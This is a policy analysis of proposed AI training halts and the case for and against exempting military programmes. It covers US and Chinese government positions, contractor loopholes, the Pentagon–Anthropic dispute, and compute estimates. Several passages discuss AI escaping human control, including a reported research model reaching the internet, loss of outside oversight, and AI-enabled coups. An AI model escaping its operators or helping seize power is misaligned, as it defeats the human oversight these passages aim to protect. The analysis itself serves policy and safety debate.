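Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The superintelligence bill remained in committee, according to Tom's Guide, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists S. 4214 at the same stage. A House version, H.R. 9442, followed on 24 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described S. 4214 as unlikely to advance in either chamber when it appeared.

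The data-centre bills, like the superintelligence bill, will lapse in January. Democrats will then control the committees that receive any new versions, which improves the chance of a hearing. The sponsors could also use the new versions to state whether the bills cover federal agencies and their contractors, which would be easier than amending the bills later over the Pentagon's objections.

### The proposals compared

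The entries for the superintelligence bill rest on its sponsors' summary and press accounts.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence bill | Data-centre bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the military? | Yes | Limits cover runs and chips generally | Not in the summary | No |
| Binds state bodies? | Yes, but the verb is weak | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Reaches contractors? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, for their own sites |
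| What may continue? | Systems below 10²⁴ FLOP, with safeguards above 10²¹ | Use of existing AI; training up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | Systems below 10²⁵ operations without banned capabilities | All training at existing sites |
| Who can grant exceptions? | Nobody for a single run; a future agency could change the threshold | A technical body for specialised runs; the Executive Council could probably loosen limits | The new department approves advanced systems after the pause | Only Congress |

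## Deciding whether to exempt military work at all

A military exemption is hardest to justify if a halt is meant to stop advanced AI from escaping human control, because a military model could escape too. The case for an exemption is stronger if the halt mainly targets misuse by companies and criminals, or if a rival could break it undetected. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a halt, so neither has had to ask for an exemption. Most of the arguments about exemptions therefore come from a wider debate about whether to slow AI down.

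### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks but have not offered to limit training. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

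Economic officials lead the US-China dialogue on AI. Its first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November. The two militaries are separately preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. War on the Rocks (2026) describes the AI dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. The dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development.

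Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that none of the written statements from the meeting include this understanding. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent's wording also leaves its scope uncertain, since "any military decisions"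 covers far more than "major military actions".

Bessent has repeatedly said that competition will continue. Before the meeting he warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations, so his position is not entirely clear. The same week, his administration tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

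Beijing has also rejected calls for a slowdown. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed slower development. Asked for a response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. But Chinese officials do not dismiss the danger. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that China's cyberspace regulator has updated its safety framework, which stresses the need to monitor whether AI could move beyond human control.

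### Why a rule on use does not limit training

Under the Shenzhen understanding, an army could train the most capable model in the world and install it in every headquarters, as long as a person is involved before any major operation begins. Training would end months before that person had a military decision to make, so if the model escaped its operators' control during training, nobody would have broken the rule.

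Inspectors could visit data centres to check compliance with a halt, but to check compliance with a rule requiring human involvement, they would have to watch command posts during operations, which few governments would allow.

A rule on use is easier to agree on than a freeze on development because each side benefits from keeping it whatever the other does. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, makes this argument in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. A commander wants control over his own weapons even if the enemy has lost control of its own. A freeze on development requires each state to give up an advantage and trust that its rival is doing the same. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on training.

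It may not achieve much on use either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides need to define which decisions must stay with humans, or commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

### The case for an exemption

A military exemption could insure a state against breakout, which is a party's open or secret move to resume forbidden training before others can respond. Amir, who doubts that states can agree on a pause, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it. A defence ministry with an exempt programme would lose less if Beijing cheated, because it would already have a recent model and experienced staff.

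But the rival would want the same insurance. Both would then be training, and neither could easily tell whether the other was taking precautions or preparing to break out. A state can also keep much of its ability to catch up without training anything. It can run existing models on its chips, employ engineers to maintain them, and plan for a restart. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a partial precedent. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff backed it on condition that the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, but they also insisted on continued underground testing, which the treaty allowed, so readiness alone did not satisfy them. Readiness to restart works only if a state detects cheating early. If a rival could train in secret for a year, the insurance argument would be much stronger, but so would the case against signing the halt at all.

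A defence ministry could argue for an exemption on the grounds that attackers using AI for cyberattacks will keep improving, so defenders need better models too. Bessent has made a similar argument about companies in a world without a halt. According to The Straits Times, he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

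Under a halt, however, the attackers' suppliers would also have to stop training frontier models. Defenders could still use the best existing models to find and repair software flaws, because that requires only inference. A new military model would help attackers as much as defenders if it leaked, because both begin by finding the flaw. It would also do little for hospitals, banks and power companies if classification kept them from using it. The case for an exemption is stronger when the attackers are criminals or states outside the agreement, who could improve their tools with small training runs. Even then, allowing a capped amount of post-training of existing models on defensive tasks would address the problem without permitting a new frontier model.

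**Expertise for judging compliance.** A state may need people who understand frontier training to recognise when someone else is doing it. No government appears to have made this argument publicly about an AI halt, but the history of nuclear test monitoring gives it some support. Los Alamos and Sandia, two American weapons laboratories, developed the sensors for the Vela satellites, which monitored for banned nuclear tests from 1963.

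Inspectors monitoring a halt would mostly need to interpret chip activity, power use and software logs, and they could practise on training runs below the threshold. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check nuclear plants for missing material although the agency builds no weapons. Over a long halt, though, a hidden programme might develop methods that inspectors had never seen. The halt's own inspectorate could employ a small team to study such methods and share its findings with every party, whereas a military team would have reasons to keep its findings secret.

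One argument for an exemption is that states might not sign a halt without it, since many people doubt that a great power would agree to bind its armed forces. War on the Rocks argues that uncertainty about AI's military value and rapid innovation will probably make great powers reluctant to accept any limits on developing it. It also argues that there has been little interest in arms control since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February. Amir similarly thinks that states will not restrain a technology they associate with survival. Neither article proposes an exemption, however. War on the Rocks favours better communication, and Amir favours rules on use.

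Great powers have accepted bans that cover their own forces, including the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the one on biological weapons. An exemption also seems unlikely to change minds in Washington. Trump has objected that regulation would stifle the technology and that slowing down would help China. Both objections would still apply to a halt that stopped American companies but let the Pentagon keep training models.

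The hardest argument to dismiss is that states will not agree to a halt without a military exemption, because it concerns what negotiators can get rather than what they should want. If this proves right, a halt with an exemption could still be worth having, since it would reduce the number of frontier projects and the commercial pressure behind them. Negotiators should first find out whether a defence ministry objects to the training ban itself or only to the inspectors.

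### The case against

**Loss of control.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a worldwide moratorium should make no exception for governments or militaries. In his view, no developer, military or civilian, knows how to make a system far more capable than humans reliably do what its makers intend. Writing about AI in general in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than people, VOA reported.

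A military exemption faces the same problem wherever negotiators set the training threshold. Training that is too dangerous for a company is probably too dangerous for an army as well, and if an army can safely train above the threshold, the threshold may be too low for everyone.

Supporters of an exemption could answer that armed forces are better at containment. Isolation could reduce the risk during training. The OpenAI research model that reached the internet in September, for example, would have had more difficulty leaving a classified network with no internet connection. But isolation would give much less protection after training, because a ministry trains a model to use it, perhaps for cyber operations or planning attacks, and those uses would require connections to other systems.

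Exempt military programmes could fuel a race like the nuclear arms race, in which, as Amir describes it, each side's efforts to make itself secure left the other feeling less secure. Analysts who can't see inside a rival's programme have to guess how far it has got, and a cautious ministry will prepare for the worst plausible guess by expanding its own work. The rival's analysts then notice the expansion, and their government may respond in kind. Companies release models that outsiders can test, but two secret programmes might race against capabilities that neither of them has. A known limit on each programme could reduce this pressure, so the argument is strongest against an exemption with no ceiling.

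**Loss of outside checks.** In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that advanced models used only inside a company could create serious risks with little outside oversight. Secrecy would be stricter in an exempt programme, because staff who disclosed a safety problem could face prosecution. The US–China dialogue may not help much. Bessent expects it to include best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times, but a classified model may never be released.

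Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, shows how badly self-supervision can work. The Department of Energy oversaw its own contractor there until the FBI raided the site in 1989, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Inspectors and legislators with security clearances can review secret work, and sometimes do it well, but there are few of them and they can't publish their evidence for other experts to check.

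**Seizure of power.** Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, and identified exclusive access to powerful capabilities as one of the main risk factors. Coups have usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI could do part of their work, including surveillance, hacking and planning.

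Without a halt, other agencies and companies might have models good enough to resist a military or intelligence body that used its own model to seize power. A halt that exempted that body would make it illegal for them to catch up, and its advantage would grow as others complied more fully. Government monopolies on nuclear weapons have not led to this result, but nuclear weapons are of little use for monitoring opponents or taking over a ministry's computers. The danger would be greatest if one intelligence agency had sole control of the model. A state could reduce it by dividing control between several bodies and giving the legislature access to records of the model's use.

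### If advanced AI would stay under control

Some people don't believe AI could escape control. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, according to Mint. For someone who agrees with him, the first argument against an exemption doesn't apply, and a race between exempt programmes looks less dangerous because neither programme would end in a loss of control.

The argument about outside checks is weaker if the model is obedient, but it still holds because an obedient model can be wrong. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. The danger of a seizure of power may even increase, since a model that reliably follows orders is more useful to plotters than one that might disobey.

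Doubt about loss of control also makes insurance against breakout more attractive. If the builders of a superintelligence could control it, a rival that built one first might gain lasting military dominance. But if nobody could control it, a second programme would add another source of danger without removing the first. The doubt has little effect on the arguments about cyberattack and expertise. People who doubt loss of control also have less reason to want a halt, so a dispute with them about military exemptions may be about the halt itself.

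### Three alternatives to an exemption

Negotiators could let armed forces use existing models freely but apply the training ban to everyone, so that no military programme advanced the frontier. The models would slowly go out of date. Software can give them new information without retraining, and a small post-training allowance would also help.

The main difficulty is the parties' unequal starting positions. Trump claims that the United States leads China by at least a year. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably "many years behind", and a state with fewer good chips can run fewer copies of any model. China would have to accept that disadvantage for as long as the halt lasted, so it might ask for better chips or access to American models in return. Washington would probably resist either request.

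A joint laboratory, such as the MAGIC consortium that Miotti and his co-authors proposed, would deal with the race more directly. American and Chinese staff would see the same results, so neither government would need to guess what the other had built. But a joint laboratory, like a national one, could lose control of a model, and its host government might seize the weights in a crisis. The politics are also unpromising. According to CBS News, Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A laboratory limited to testing existing models would be a more realistic start, since Bessent already wants the two countries to exchange testing methods.

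The remaining alternative is a halt with no military exemption but a right to withdraw. Armed forces would be under the same ban as everyone else until their government decided the agreement threatened its security and withdrew. Withdrawal is public, so other states would know they needed to respond, whereas an exempt programme could advance for years without their knowledge. However, a state could prepare while still a member and leave when it was ready to train.

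If a halt allowed unrestricted use of existing models and included a right to withdraw, a defence ministry would keep its current tools, and its government could lawfully restart training if a rival cheated. The ministry would still lack a newer model when it discovered the cheating. That would matter more the longer a rival could train undetected and the longer the ministry would need to catch up, so negotiators should ask for estimates of both before they grant an exemption as insurance against cheating.

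## Working out who could keep training under an exemption

As of early December 2026, companies had trained every frontier model known to the public. A defence ministry with an exemption could try to train its own, but it would probably start by hiring a company that the halt had stopped. An assessment of who could use an exemption therefore has to cover contractors as well as governments. Either would need enough chips, staff who have managed large training runs, useful data and the legal authority to begin.

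### American government bodies

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gets its most capable AI from companies. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told officials to put suppliers' newest models into military use within 30 days of public release. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for three million military and civilian staff, launched with a focus on models from companies such as Google and xAI. In the strategy, the department also promises more computing power, much of it through partnerships with companies and a platform the Energy Department is building, but it does not order anyone to train a frontier model.

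The department has data that no company can match. Its chief AI office may release any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and the strategy lists two decades of combat and intelligence records among America's main advantages. Those records would probably help more in post-training a model for military tasks than in pre-training, which needs much broader material.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) clarified the legal basis for government training on 5 June. It directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models, but allows them to "develop AI technologies internally" where a commercial product would not meet their security or mission needs. It sets no limit on the size of such a model. It also orders a plan for secure AI computing facilities, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must carry out the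 memorandum within existing law, so it could not override a halt enacted by Congress. But if the halt excluded national security, an agency could cite the memorandum as permission to train.

Congress has so far asked the department to plan for very advanced AI. The 2026 defence authorisation act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. As Kraus describes it, the committee forecasts AI progress, studies rivals and prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most work requiring human thought. Those tasks don't include training models, but under a halt the committee would be a natural place for the department to prepare its case for an exemption.

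In June, Representative Pat Harrigan (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the department assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The proposal is not law. It suggests that no such project existed, since there would be little reason to assess the value of one already under way. But the January strategy has a classified annex and the June memorandum called for another, so a secret project can't be ruled out.

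**The Energy Department's laboratories** are the strongest candidates for government-run training. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in peak speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. In October 2025 the department announced two AI machines for Argonne, a civilian laboratory near Chicago. Equinox was to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and arrive in 2026, and Solstice was to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s. The department also announced an AMD machine called Lux for Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Negotiators should check which of the announced machines are running.

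The laboratories also have relevant staff. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge tested ways to train a trillion-parameter model on about 3,000 of the chips in Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer. They measured speed and did not complete the training, so the work showed they could manage the hardware but not that they could produce a competitive model. The Genesis Mission, a presidential programme from November 2025, directs the department to train scientific models, and the June memorandum extends the programme to national-security work.

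Even these laboratories depend on companies. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice, at Argonne, which industry was also meant to use. If a halt exempted government machines without restricting who could use them, a company might continue its training at Argonne.

**The intelligence agencies** are harder to assess because their computing budgets are secret. They rent some of their capacity, and the CIA has bought classified cloud services from Amazon since 2013. The National Security Agency (NSA) employs many mathematicians and has large stores of intercepted communications. According to Kraus, the defence act requires intelligence agencies to track the AI systems they build as well as those they buy, but this does not reveal how large the in-house systems are. The NSA also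 uses commercial frontier models, and in June parts of it lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

### China's army and its civilian partners

Public evidence about Chinese military AI is thin. It consists mostly of research papers, procurement notices and claims by foreign governments, and none of it establishes that the People's Liberation Army has trained a frontier model.

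Two Chinese army institutions are the most likely to try training under an exemption. The Academy of Military Sciences leads much of the army's research, and the National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe supercomputers. The best-known published example of their work with language models is ChatBIT, which researchers including academy staff described in a 2024 paper. They fine-tuned a small open model from Meta on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. This was modest work, post-training a company's model as an American agency might. But an army would have little reason to publish its best work, so ChatBIT is weak evidence about what the army can do now.

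China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder to separate the army from companies. Under Xi Jinping it became a national strategy for sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military organisations. Chinese law also lets the state requisition civilian property for defence mobilisation and requires organisations to support intelligence work. The army might therefore get access to a company's cluster without building its own. The existence of these powers doesn't show how often the state uses them, and treating every Chinese AI company as part of the army would be a mistake.

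The American government does not seem confident about the facts either. Harrigan would have the Pentagon build a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, with their key staff, suppliers and likely timetables. This uncertainty is a reason to ask both countries to declare their military programmes before negotiators grant an exemption from a halt, since negotiators would otherwise not know how large an exemption they were giving China.

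### Whether any government trains frontier models

No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model, but some public institutions have trained large ones. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained on a public machine with between 6 and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well above the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft but far behind the frontier. Governments can therefore already break a strict halt with their own staff and machines, although reaching the frontier would be much harder.

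The table summarises what each body is known to have. The entries on staff are partly judgements, because governments do not publish how many of their employees have worked on frontier training.

| Body | Chips | Staff | Data | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Total not public; relies partly on company data centres | Probably few with frontier experience | Military and intelligence records | June memorandum allows internal development |
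| Energy laboratories | About 44,000 H100-equivalents in El Capitan; larger AI machines announced | Supercomputing experts; some have tested large-model training | Scientific and nuclear-weapons data | Genesis Mission, plus the June memorandum |
| US intelligence agencies | Secret; includes rented capacity | Many mathematicians; AI training experience unknown | Intercepts, satellite images and reports | June memorandum |
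| China's army | Unknown | Research academies and universities | Unknown | State powers to direct civilian resources |
| Companies with defence contracts | Most frontier training capacity | Most people with frontier experience | Web, licensed and user data; military data by contract | Only if the exemption covers contractors |

### How a company could continue through a defence contract

Suppose a halt exempts "activities for defence or national security", whoever carries them out, and begins while a company is halfway through a commercial frontier training run. The company could try to turn the run into a defence project and finish it.

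To keep training under a military exemption, a company would first need a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI prototypes, and federal law exempts such agreements from many ordinary purchasing rules. Officials could sign a similar agreement that names the company's unfinished training run. They might not need to pay for most of the run, because the company would have a reason to cover the cost. The rules of a halt could prevent this by exempting only runs that the government ordered before they began and funds in full.

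The January strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, but that clause would not authorise the run. It stops suppliers from forbidding lawful military uses of their products, while whether the training is lawful would still depend on the halt. Mondaq (2026) expects the June memorandum's principles to become requirements for suppliers, so further contract terms may follow.

The strategy's monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could matter more, because it has the authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". If a halt rested only on Pentagon policy, the board could probably waive it for a favoured project, but it could not waive an act of Congress. Negotiators should therefore require the United States to enact the halt by statute, and other countries to do the equivalent.

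The company would then redesignate its cluster. For unclassified work, it might only need to change the contract and the accounts, without moving any chips. Classified work would take longer because the company would need a security clearance for the site, which involves a review of any foreign ownership, and approval to handle secret data on the machines. A cluster shared with commercial customers would be especially difficult to approve. The January strategy directs officials to speed up such approvals and to accept those granted by one another, so the process may become easier.

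Classifying a company's training run could keep inspectors from examining it, though it would not make the run lawful. Under the executive order that has governed American classification since 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Officials probably could not classify information about a private run before the company had a government contract, but they might be able to afterwards. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law or restrain competition, but an outsider would struggle to prove either motive. The rules of a halt could reduce the problem by listing the large civilian clusters on the first day and forbidding their transfer to exempt work.

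Staffing would be the main delay in a classified project. Security clearances often take months and normally go only to US citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign nationals. The June memorandum provides for help with vetting and a reserve of outside AI experts for national-security work, but neither would get a whole training team cleared quickly. Some employees may also refuse to take part, even in an unclassified project that requires no clearances. More than 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google later let the contract lapse.

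Once the contract, cluster and staff were in place, the same run could continue from its last saved checkpoint. The company might also keep the model, because under the Pentagon's usual procurement rules contractors generally own what they develop, and the government gets broader rights to use it where public money paid for the work. To stop a company from profiting, an exemption could require the government to hold the only copy of the weights and bar the company from using them commercially.

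If the company refused to take part, the government might try to compel it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Courts have not settled whether that includes training an AI model. But Judge Rita Lin records in the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed applying the law to Anthropic in 2026, a few days before the government took action against the company.

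The Defense Production Act protects people from penalties for what they do to comply with an order issued under it. A company that continued training under such an order might argue that it could not be punished for breaking the halt. Congress could close this gap with a sentence stating that the act does not authorise forbidden training or protect anyone who carries it out.

A Chinese company could use much the same route, perhaps with fewer formal steps, given the state's powers over civilian resources. If negotiators close this route in American procurement law, they will need matching commitments from the Chinese government.

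### What the Anthropic dispute revealed about suppliers

The Pentagon's dependence on AI companies became clear in 2026, when it tried to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In March it was still the only one deployed on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and it was mainly used to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

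The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered contractors to end commercial dealings with it, and set a six-month handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

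OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks that night. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*. The Pentagon had replaced one company with another and had no comparable model of its own.

This dependence could limit an exempt programme, because the government might need a long time to assemble a capable team if the leading companies refused to train for the military during a halt. But their refusal is not a dependable safeguard, because another supplier may accept, as OpenAI did, and the June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

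The dispute also gave the government a reason to depend less on its AI suppliers. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the June memorandum came directly from the dispute. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without government approval. The simplest way to do that may be to keep the weights on government machines. An agency that held the weights could then post-train the model without the supplier's help, and so make more use of any exemption.

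### The March memo as a small exemption

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Her memo also allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", as Reuters (2026) reported. The conditions were fairly strict:

- Davies alone could grant an exemption.
- The activity had to be mission-critical and directly support national-security operations.
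- No viable alternative could exist.
- The unit had to submit a full plan for reducing the risks, which needed approval.

Putting one named official in charge is worth copying, because it makes clear who is responsible for each decision. Davies was a better judge than the commanders who wanted to keep Claude, since she had also signed the order to remove it. But she worked for the same department, so other governments taking part in a halt would have little reason to trust a decision like hers.

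The condition about alternatives would work badly during a halt. In March a unit that asked to keep Claude had to explain why it could not use a model from OpenAI, Google or another supplier. A halt would prevent those companies from training newer models, so a ministry could always claim that nothing else matched the one it wanted to train. Drafters should instead ask whether an existing model, with modest post-training, could do the job.

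The CBS News and Reuters accounts mention no maximum length for an exemption, no cap on how much a unit could use Claude, and no duty to publish the number granted. The June memorandum is stricter about length and reporting. Its waivers, which let companies keep contracts that agencies would otherwise end, can last no more than a year, and agency heads must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. But it allows waivers on much broader grounds, including testing and threat-intelligence sharing.

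Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work and certify that they had done so within the 180 days. Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, told Reuters that many would struggle to check their whole supply chain, partly because some software might include Anthropic's open-source code. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Under a halt, officials could use similar certificates to find out whether subcontractors were helping with a forbidden run. Training would be easier to certify than the origin of every piece of software, because training needs a large cluster.

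### What became of the ban

The Pentagon missed its deadline for moving classified work off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials still planned in September to finish by October. She also reported early use of frontier models tuned for military work, so at least some of the replacements had probably gone through post-training.

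On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This use came about four weeks after the 180 days ended, and may have continued partly because Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

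The reports do not establish whether exemptions covered the late use or whether it broke the order. Outsiders would have the same difficulty telling whether an exemption covered a training programme, and more would be at stake. Publishing each exemption's start and end dates would help, even if the details stayed secret.

The ban's legal status was still uncertain in late November. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in a case about the broader federal restrictions. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The rulings concern different statutes, so they conflict less than they appear to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case required a bad motive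 on the company's part, while the appeals court found that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act did not.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the required review, and cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what could be lost under the ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*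 that the full court would probably take the case.

The case did not concern a halt, but the appeals court's approach to it could affect an exemption. In April the court refused to block the ban while the case continued, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September it asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, Steptoe notes. If a halt let a defence secretary approve any training run that national security required, an American court might review that decision just as lightly. Conditions that a judge can check without second-guessing military needs, such as when a run began, who paid for it and which machines it used, would be harder to evade.

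## Estimating how far an exempt programme could advance

A ministry or contractor with an exemption can advance only as far as its chips, methods and staff allow. Its computing power is fairly easy to estimate, but its methods and staff are much harder to assess. Over several years, better methods can matter about as much as more chips.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is a simple product:

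training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another, or when hardware fails.

Suppose an exempt programme has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about seven hours (25,000 seconds), and 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. It would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year.

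Because the terms multiply, halving either the chips or the utilisation doubles the time. Utilisation of 40% is probably optimistic for a new team. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training at two Chinese companies, whose chips exchange data more slowly than H100s. It assumes at most 20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that time generating answers.

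A large defence ministry could afford the training run itself. A 10²⁶ FLOP run at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million chip-hours. It would cost roughly $100 million to $210 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed, about the price of one or two F-35 fighters.

### Comparison with published training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI. The table shows how long the hypothetical programme would need to repeat this run and some smaller ones. The author calculated the times, and all the FLOP totals except DeepSeek's are Epoch AI estimates.

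| Model | Training FLOP | 100,000 chips at 40% | 100,000 chips at 20% | 10,000 chips at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (pre-training only) | about 10²⁵ | 3 days | 6 days | 4 weeks |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 12 days | 2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 22 days | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 weeks | 3 months | 14 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 10 months | 4 years |

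Some of these totals are rough. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch has also estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

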